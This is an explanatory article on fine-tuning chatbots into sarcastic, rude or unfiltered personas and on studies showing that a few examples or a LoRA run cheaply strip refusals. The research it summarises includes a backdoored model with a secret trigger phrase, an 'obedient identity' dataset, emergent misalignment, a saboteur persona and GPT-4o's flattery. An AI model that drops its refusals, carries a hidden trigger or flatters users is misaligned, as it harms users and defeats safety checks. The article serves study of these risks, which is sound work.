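# Fine-tuning AI chatbots into edgy or unfiltered personas, and how easily safety behaviour is lost

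## What are a persona, a refusal and fine-tuning?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. A company has trained it to answer in the role of a helpful assistant. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training gives the chatbot a persona, the consistent character it presents, including its tone, attitudes and apparent values. Training also teaches it to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb, and these responses are called refusals.

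Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples, which changes the weights again. A company may use it to get answers in its house style. Some people use it to give a chatbot an edgy persona, meaning a sarcastic, profane, rude or provocative one. Others want an unfiltered model, which seldom refuses, whatever its tone. These are different goals, but a model fine-tuned only for an edgy voice may not keep its refusals.

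### Where the manner and the refusals come from

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book (an online textbook on training chatbots), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany.

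To predict text well, a model needs more than grammar. For example, to continue a quarrel on a web forum plausibly, it needs some representation of the people quarrelling, including their tempers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens the base model to an author who can write many characters. These include sarcastic and cruel characters, even before anyone has tried to turn the model into a chatbot.

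Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the responses, and training updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, think post-training refines one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the base model could write. They are unsure how complete this account is.

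The Assistant's default manner is partly deliberate. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* recounts that Anthropic added a stage called character training with Claude 3. The book also describes training on human preferences as largely a matter of style.

A chatbot's persona is partly accidental. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had not intended that personality, and the results of its standard pre-launch tests had generally looked good.

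Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output. It uses the same methods as the rest of post-training, but with different examples and rewards. Meta safety-trained Llama 2-Chat using reinforcement learning from human feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). Llama 2-Chat is a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

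None of this seems to erase what the model learned earlier. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that two chatbots fine-tuned on a few harmful examples then answered kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered. It infers that the fine-tuning had removed a guardrail and exposed behaviour that was already there.

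The company that makes a model decides which requests it should refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. Some are hard rules that no user or developer can override, and these rule out helping someone make a bomb. Others are defaults, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, even though a lower-ranking rule discourages abuse. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

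The document lets users choose a rude voice but not remove the hard refusals. Developers can't write that distinction directly into a model's weights, so they have to train it with examples. OpenAI concedes that models can inadvertently learn behaviour in training that conflicts with the document.

### Three changes that all pass for "unfiltered"

People call a chatbot "unfiltered" when it swears, when it answers everything, and sometimes when it seems to wish people ill. Two requests are enough to tell these meanings apart, one asking why a loaf of bread won't rise and the other asking for an email that will trick a colleague into giving up a password.

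| Model | The bread question | The password email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Politely suggests old yeast or a cold kitchen | Declines politely |
| Changed tone only | Gives the same advice, with insults about the loaf | Declines, and swears at the user for asking |
| Fewer refusals only | Politely suggests old yeast or a cold kitchen | Writes the email, politely |
| Harmful aims | May slip in advice that would hurt the baker, or express contempt for people | May write it and volunteer further harm, or may still decline |

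A changed tone shows up in the first harmless exchange, but a loss of refusals shows up only when someone makes a harmful request. The polite unfiltered model and the ordinary assistant answer the bread question identically. The evidence for harmful aims ("aims" is shorthand here for a pattern in what the model writes) is harm that nobody requested. Marks and colleagues cite the best-known example, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it went on to express a desire to harm humans. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or hostile behaviour after training on narrow data that did not call for it.

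Their account also gives a reason to suspect that the three changes might occur together. If training shifts the model towards the kind of character likely to have written the examples, the same example can fit more than one character. They suggest that bad medical advice might come from someone malicious or someone being sarcastic. Only experiments can settle whether insults and swearing work the same way.

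### Four ways to change a chatbot, and who can stop them

The lightest method is a system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation, for instance to talk like a pirate. It works without changing the model's weights, and the provider's hard rules are supposed to outrank it. The provider runs the model on its own machines, so it can also monitor the traffic. According to OpenAI's developer page *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, or block an individual user. Editing a prompt can also be faster than changing the weights. In the flattery episode, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the problem, but going back to the earlier model took about another 24 hours.

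Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining, by adding to or subtracting from its internal signals. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found an internal feature that is strongly active on sarcastic human writing, and injecting it made the Assistant sarcastic. Refusal has a similar internal direction. Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* reports a broader one, the main line of variation among personas in three models, which ran from roles like consultant and analyst at one end to ghost and hermit at the other. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so only the provider and anyone who holds a copy of the weights can do it. The provider can prevent it only on its own machines.

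With a provider's fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The customer can use the resulting model but never holds its weights, so the provider can intervene at several points. Microsoft screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

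A known weakness of screening the data is that a dataset can do damage without containing anything openly harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, therefore built an auditing agent that receives the dataset and the model before and after training, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score before deployment. Only a party with access to the dataset and both versions of the model can run this audit.

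These services are also becoming scarcer. OpenAI announced on May 7, 2026 that organisations without a history of fine-tuning could no longer start. According to an email a customer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers have until January 6, 2027. Microsoft extended its GPT-4o fine-tuning service into the second half of 2026.

There is no such checkpoint with downloaded weights. The person doing the fine-tuning picks the data, runs the job on owned or rented hardware and keeps the result, and the original developer may never know. Lermen and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model after release, so testing what fine-tuning might do to it needs to happen before then.

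### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, works from pairs of a prompt *x* and an example answer *y*. The model assigns a probability to each successive token of the answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one), given the prompt and the tokens so far. Training adjusts the weights *θ* so as to lower this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

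Training raises the probability of the example answers. Suppose an example answer opens with an insult, and the model gives the insult's first token a probability of 0.01. That token adds about 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. Pre-training uses the same loss function. According to the RLHF Book, fine-tuning differs mostly in its data and in that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions.

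The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the example answers. If none of them is a refusal, no term rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests or penalises it for stopping. Whether the model keeps refusing depends on how much the new answers and the old refusals rely on the same weights.

Updating every weight of a big model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains a small add-on made of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

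$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Whoever runs the training picks the rank *r*, which is a small number. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses this width as its example. At rank 16, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original. *B* starts as all zeros, so *BA* is also zero and the model is unchanged when training begins.

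LoRA is based on the hypothesis that adapting a model takes a change with few independent directions, or a low rank. On GPT-3, where the full rank can be as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. With rank 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, the add-on for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. A hundred customised versions would then need about 354 gigabytes in all, instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies.

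So a persona can be a small file that people share and attach to a model they already have. They can remove it by subtracting *BA*, which restores *W*. A small file can still change behaviour a lot, because *BA* has the same 4,096 by 4,096 shape as *W* and can shift every entry.

### How researchers measure safety, and what a low refusal rate can hide

Researchers test a model's safeguards by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines, and the harmful-response rate is the share that it answers with harmful content. The two need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, a fine-tuned model might refuse 5 requests out of 100, give usable harmful answers to 35 and produce gibberish for the other 60. Judged by its 5% refusal rate alone, the model seems to have lost nearly all its safeguards, but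 its harmful-response rate is 35%.

The easiest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases of apology. This can work well when the aim is only to count refusals. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 783 answers from one of their fine-tuned models. Phrase matching had found 3 refusals, and the person found one more.

Phrase matching can mislead when researchers count every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. One type of jailbreak translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Phrase matching scored 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, scored 4 (2.7%) as successes using written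 criteria. Disagreement alone doesn't prove which scorer is wrong, and the researchers had no human labels to check the judge against. But they read the 50 final answers from one of the three models, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

The judge's criteria came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The score is

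$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does gibberish. An answer with ratings of 4 and 5 scores 0.875.

Souly and colleagues checked this against human ratings. Five labellers rated answers from four models, which gave 1,361 usable cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and the StrongREJECT judge by 0.01. Phrase matching's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks in the test correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while the judge's ranking correlated strongly with it (0.85).

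One of their examples could have come from an edgy chatbot. The answer opens with a villain's laugh, swears, promises to help, and then offers nothing except chopped-up pieces of the question. Two older automated scorers rated it a complete success for the attacker, and StrongREJECT gave it zero. (Some judges also react to the swearing itself, which is awkward when the thing under test is a profane persona.)

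Jailbreaks often produce empty answers like these because, as Souly and colleagues found, the prompts that defeat safety training tend to make the model less capable as well. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do this. The other three models in their test gave too few harmful answers to study, so they added Dolphin, a version of the open-weight Mixtral that its maker had fine-tuned to remove the safety training. Dolphin often gave good answers to harmful requests. A fine-tuned model that rarely refuses may therefore be giving empty answers or good ones, and somebody has to score them to find out.

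Safety scores vary by chance even when the scoring is good. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, and two fine-tuning runs on the same data can differ only in the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested how much such trivial differences affect safety scores across 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, and found that fine-tuning made the scores less consistent. A gap of a few percentage points between two fine-tuned models may therefore be due to chance.

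## How little training gives a chatbot an edgy voice?

OpenAI's guides to fine-tuning use a stock character called Marv, a chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. In one guide, *Fine-tuning best practices*, each Marv example is a short conversation. For example, a user asks how far away the Moon is, and the chatbot gives the distance. The user then asks for more sarcasm, and the chatbot repeats the distance with a jibe about whether a few kilometres matter. The guide excludes the plain answer from the loss, so the model learns only from the sarcastic one.

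Marv needs very few examples. The service requires at least 10, but OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good ones and, if they have no effect, rethinking the task before writing more. It expects each doubling of the data to bring a similar gain, so going from 50 to 100 examples should help about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. This advice covers fine-tuning in general, though, and OpenAI gives no measurements for Marv.

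The training costs almost nothing. OpenAI bills it by the token, so

$$\text{cost} = \text{examples} \times \text{tokens per example} \times \text{passes} \times \text{price per token}$$

where a pass is one complete run through the examples. The company's price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, still shows $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, although the service is closed to new customers. Suppose a Marv dataset has 100 examples of 100 tokens each, and training makes three passes. That comes to 30,000 tokens, which cost 75 cents on GPT-4.1 and 15 cents on the mini version. Even 1,000 examples would cost only $7.50 on the larger model. Writing the examples is the bigger job, and another language model can do most of it.

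### A test with rude customer service

*Our Humble Attempt at “How Much Data Is Needed to Fine-Tune”* describes an informal test that Zhang and three friends ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They wanted a voice much ruder than Marv's, and they chose rudeness because GPT-4 was good at it on request and GPT-3.5 was not. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 exchanges in which a customer service agent is nasty to a customer, ten for each combination of ten places (such as a cinema or a car wash) and ten situations (such as a refund or a declined card).

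The friends fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 on different amounts of this data. They rated the models' replies for rudeness from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. The copy trained on 1,000 examples was the rudest, ahead of GPT-4. In ten other scenarios, unrelated to customer service, a copy trained on just 100 examples was nearly as rude as GPT-4. Each copy cost less than $5 to train.

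The rudeness spread well beyond the situations in the training data. The test used only 20 scenarios, rated by the experimenters themselves, so it can't show whether 50 or 300 training examples are needed. It suggests that the number is in the hundreds at most.

A model can also learn more than the tone. In *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages*, Willison describes how Ross Lazerowitz spent $83.20 training GPT-3.5 on 140,000 of his own workplace chat messages. When Lazerowitz asked the trained model for a 500-word blog post, it replied that it would work on that in the morning. Training raises the probability of everything the examples have in common, and people in office chats often put things off. A dataset of edgy replies will also teach whatever else those replies share, such as being short or unhelpful.

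### RightWingGPT and GPT-4chan

A chatbot's political opinions also took little training to change. In January 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them classed its answers as left-leaning. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes how he then built a model with the opposite slant, called RightWingGPT. He started with 578 hand-curated answers, of which 354 were right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 were longer answers on political topics. He drew partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He then had a language model reword the questions to enlarge the dataset.

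RightWingGPT consistently chose right-of-centre answers on political tests that Rozado had kept out of the training data. The computing for all the trials, training and testing cost less than $300. Rozado started from a model called Davinci, which he placed in the GPT-3.5 family in this March report but in the GPT-3 family in a February post that Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes. Either way, it was far weaker than today's models.

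The method also works in other directions. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado describes three later models, LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, which again needed only modest computing power. All of these tests measured political opinions, not whether the models became ruder or refused less.

GPT-4chan was trained on far more data. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the web forum 4chan. Fortune (2022) reports that the data consisted of 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, more than 200,000 times the number of answers Rozado started with. The project took about three months, according to The Gradient (2022). Kilcher then used bots running the model to write over 30,000 posts on the board in a few days.

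Kilcher was pleased with the imitation and said it captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust. Many of the board's users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist views, and the model produced the same kinds of hate speech. It learned the tone and the hatred together because the posts contained both. Kilcher was trying to reproduce a whole community, so his project doesn't show how few posts would have been enough to give the model an edgy voice.

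He also pointed out that GPT-4chan slightly beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The Gradient's article explains that all three models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could raise its score just by losing some misconceptions and answering more randomly.

The model's release was as controversial as its content. It was hosted on Hugging Face, whose chief executive called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" in KCramer's forum thread *Decision to Post*, but at first left the weights up with warnings. The site later restricted access to the model and then withdrew it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

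### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues ran a much larger and more careful experiment. They gave 11 personas to each of three small open-weight chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (8B means 8 billion weights). The personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and devoted to the good of humanity) and misaligned (a saboteur that hides malice inside advice that looks helpful). None of the 11 is profane, though other researchers have trained a model to swear and then tested its refusals.

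The training has three stages. First, a person writes a "constitution" for the persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease people gently as long as the teasing stays respectful.

The second stage turns the constitution into training data. A larger model, the teacher, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model, the student, answers the same prompts in its ordinary manner. Each prompt *x* then has a preferred answer *y*⁺ from the teacher and a rejected answer *y*⁻ from the student. Maiya and colleagues train on these pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation, whose standard loss is

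$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the student before training, *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and *β* is a constant the experimenter chooses. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which only trains a model towards the new voice, this loss also trains it away from its old one.

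In the third stage, the student generates 10,000 answers to prompts that ask it to reflect on its own character, plus 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and then trains on all 12,000. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant", and two sarcastic copies had an extremely detailed discussion about watching paint dry.

This is far more data than Marv's 50 examples. But people write only the ten or so statements and a few sample prompts for each, and models generate nearly everything else. Both training stages use LoRA, so the finished persona is still a small add-on.

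#### Measuring a persona without asking for it

Maiya and colleagues tested personas by measuring revealed preferences, meaning the choices a model makes in practice, because earlier studies had found that chatbots' descriptions of themselves match people's impressions only weakly. They gave the model two traits drawn at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one, without revealing which, when answering a real user's message. A judge model then classified each answer by which of the two traits it showed. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, a rating borrowed from chess that rises when the model picks that trait over another.

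The loving and flourishing personas made the models less arrogant, and the misaligned one made them more argumentative and less remorseful. Scores for the opposite traits also fell, even though the constitutions described only the behaviour that the experimenters wanted. The three models also became more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of the 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

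#### Fine-tuning against prompts and steering

To test how firmly the personas held, the team compared fine-tuning with a system prompt and with steering. They collected answers to 500 ordinary prompts, first as written and then with an added instruction to drop the persona, worded eight different ways. A separate program, trained to recognise the 11 personas, then classified each answer by persona. It would fail if the chatbot had returned to its standard helpful voice.

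Prompted personas broke easily. Steered personas held up much better on Llama and Gemma, but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuned personas held up best on average across the three models, and the third stage of training improved that average further.

In another test, the experimenters gave the fine-tuned chatbot an answer from the original version and asked it to say more, so that it had a page of bland text to imitate. They scored its follow-ups with F1, a measure of the recognition program's accuracy where 1 is perfect. A judge model also compared the full method's answers with prompted and steered ones and chose the more coherent of each pair.

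| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after a bland first answer, without the third stage (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after a bland first answer, full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the prompted version | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than the steered version | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Gemma's 56.5% is close to 50%, so on that model prompting gave answers about as coherent as fine-tuning did. To Maiya and colleagues, Gemma seemed to exaggerate less than the other two models when playing a part. In one case, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic gave a garbled answer to a question about vaccines, with a run of capitals and a very long hyphenated word, while the fine-tuned version was sarcastic but readable.

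GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher, but it also judged coherence and picked out the traits, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. The paper acknowledges this risk of circularity and recommends checks with human raters and other judges.

#### Does the voice cost any ability?

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except where a persona calls for it. They ran five standard tests on the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas. The misaligned Llama fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as might be expected given that its constitution encourages misleading answers. The other two personas mostly stayed within a few points of the original model's scores.

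In their figures, however, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell by about seven points with both benign personas, from 54.7% to 47.9% and 47.4%, with standard errors of 1.2 points or less. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than ten points. "Little effect" is fair as an average but not for every test. The researchers didn't run these tests on the sarcastic or humorous personas, so whether sarcasm makes a chatbot less capable remains open.

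In one of the paper's examples, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama declines in a single flat sentence, while the sarcastic version mocks the user's dreams of becoming the next Schwarzenegger and recommends legal supplements. The paper counts both responses as refusals, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate a refusal rate.

### When is a prompt enough?

A prompt alone can make a chatbot sarcastic. Anthropic's *Hal the humorous helper* is a ready-made system prompt for an assistant that mixes real information with irony and playful jabs. Even Marv has a version without fine-tuning, *Marv the sarcastic chat bot*, which is a prompt containing one sentence of instruction and three sample exchanges. There is little reason to fine-tune for short conversations with a capable model and a user who plays along.

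Fine-tuning helps when the model does not readily adopt the voice, as with GPT-3.5 and rudeness, or when users try to talk it out of character. It can also save money on a busy service by shortening the system prompt, which the model processes again with each message. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023, it advertised "custom tone" as a use and said that early testers had cut their prompts by up to 90%. But OpenAI's guide advises developers to keep the full instructions in every training example, especially with fewer than 100 examples, and warns that the model may need more examples without them.

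The other advantage is persistence. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a prompted character lasts, using seven models and eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about itself, and in the other half the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the model the same test questions each time. A judge model rated the character's knowledge, style and consistency during the conversations.

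All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell faster when the user wanted practical help. The models drifted back towards the way they answer without a persona, rather than becoming erratic. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones had dropped by 41%. Even the longest conversations fitted within every model's input limit, so the models still had the persona instructions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing amount of other text dilutes those instructions. Larger models drifted less, but the problem remained significant in the largest.

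Few users would see the full effect, since 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Neither team ran the direct comparison. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested only prompted personas, and Maiya and colleagues' follow-up test stopped at the second answer. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that a fine-tuned Marv would be as sarcastic in the hundredth round as in the first.

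The drift affected refusals as well. At the start of a conversation, the models playing characters complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without a persona. As the characters faded, the models went back to refusing more of these requests.

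## How little training removes refusals on purpose?

A prompt's effect on refusals fades, but when fine-tuning removes them, they are gone from every conversation with that model and with every copy of it. In 2023, two research teams found that it takes very little training to remove refusals deliberately, and models from 2025 and 2026 are not much more resistant.

### Three kinds of training data

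Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI would fine-tune for its customers, and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. The judge model, GPT-4, rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rates below are the shares of answers rated 5.

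The team began with openly harmful examples that paired a harmful request with an answer that carried it out. After training on ten of these, which cost less than 20 cents, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 293 of 330 test requests, up from 6. None of the training examples appeared in the test. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers was a little lower, at 50% after 10 examples and 80% after 50. Even so, the ten-example run adjusted Llama 2's weights only five times, while safety training had used thousands or millions of examples.

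The second dataset consisted of ten conversations in which the chatbot takes on a new identity as a completely obedient agent and willingly does innocent tasks. None of the requests or answers were harmful. After the most effective runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3% of the test requests and Llama 2 to 72.1%, up from zero for both. After a shorter training run, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was only 7.3%.

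This experiment is the closest of the three to persona training, because the examples changed the chatbot's identity and contained nothing harmful. But they also taught it to begin every answer by agreeing, and either change could have caused the loss of refusals. The researchers also kept the instruction to be obedient in the prompt during the test. That instruction had no such effect on the original models, so the training clearly made the difference, but the result doesn't show how the trained models would have behaved without the instruction. The experiment also tested an obedient persona rather than an edgy one, and a sarcastic character could just as easily refuse requests.

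The third kind of data came from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. A company might use them to make a model better at following instructions. Training on Alpaca raised the number of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo from 18 to 105 out of 330. Llama 2 also gave more harmful answers after training on either collection, or on a third one about images. The models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than other harmful requests.

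| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient identity (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

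The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training.

Qi and colleagues worry about customers who weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, as can happen when they train it on Alpaca. They imagine someone who fine-tunes a chatbot as a tutor for high school students, trusts the original safeguards and never checks them. The accidental losses were much smaller than the deliberate ones. Models gave harmful answers to a third of harmful requests after accidental losses, compared with nine-tenths after deliberate ones.

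OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time but let all 100 openly harmful examples through. A better screen was possible, since the GPT-4 judge gave every one the top score for harmfulness. Neither the judge nor any of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the ten obedience examples.

Testing the model after training can fail too. In another run, Qi and colleagues trained a model on 100 harmful examples that contained a secret phrase and 100 examples of proper refusals. The model gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of test requests without the phrase, so it would have looked fairly safe to an inspector. When the researchers added the phrase, the rate rose to 63.3%. They reported their results to OpenAI before publication, and the company may have tightened its checks since.

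### Did the model get worse at anything else?

In the same month, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The largest has 70 billion weights, ten times as many as the version Qi and colleagues used. LoRA made the training small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), and each model cost less than $200 to train, including GPU rental.

The original 70-billion-weight model refused 618 of the team's 783 harmful requests, or 78.9%. The fine-tuned one refused 4, about 0.5%. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 requests, it refused 5. (AdvBench is repetitive. The team found 24 slight variations on one question about building a bomb, which was part of the reason for writing a new test.)

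The fine-tuned model showed no sign of losing general ability. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, though gains that small probably mean nothing. The preserved ability was the more worrying half of the result, since a model that never refuses would be of little use to anyone if it could no longer reason well.

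The two tests measure general ability, though, not whether the answers to harmful requests were correct. For those requests, Lermen and colleagues counted refusals and printed a selection of the answers.

Llama 2-Chat's refusals were already unreliable before fine-tuning. The original models refused only 30% to 50% of the AdvBench requests when the researchers used a simple jailbreak, so a patient user could have got many harmful answers without fine-tuning. With the same jailbreak, the fine-tuned models refused none of the requests.

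### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now outdated, and their makers had not designed them to withstand hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI did consider hostile fine-tuning before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with its best training methods. One part of the attack used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0%. With some adjustment of the training settings, the model also kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

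The study doesn't give a price for removing the refusals. It assumes an attacker who can spend millions of dollars on computing, but that budget also covers training the model to be better at biology and hacking.

A February security blog post by Microsoft (2026) described an attack that needed only one training prompt. The researchers used a form of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to make models safer, but changed what it rewarded. The prompt was a fairly mild request that didn't mention violence or crime, and the researchers supplied no example answer. Training on it weakened the safeguards of all 15 models they tried, which had between 7 and 20 billion weights and came from six families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. The smaller gpt-oss model, which they examined in detail, became more willing to help with harmful requests in every category of a standard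 safety test, not just the category of the training prompt.

The training was larger than "one prompt" suggests, because the model wrote many answers to that prompt and a judge model scored each one. Most of the information about what to do came from those scores. Even so, an attacker no longer needs to find or write harmful answers, which was the laborious part of the 2023 method. Microsoft also says small amounts of data can shift a model's safety without making it less useful, but the post gives no refusal rates, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

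The most capable model in this group is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released with open weights in the late summer of 2026. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards. Simple methods got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated trials, but the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that two of the three methods relied on what the attacker wrote to the model, and that these worked in 64% and 92% of trials. The third removed the refusals from the weights, and the model then complied in every trial.

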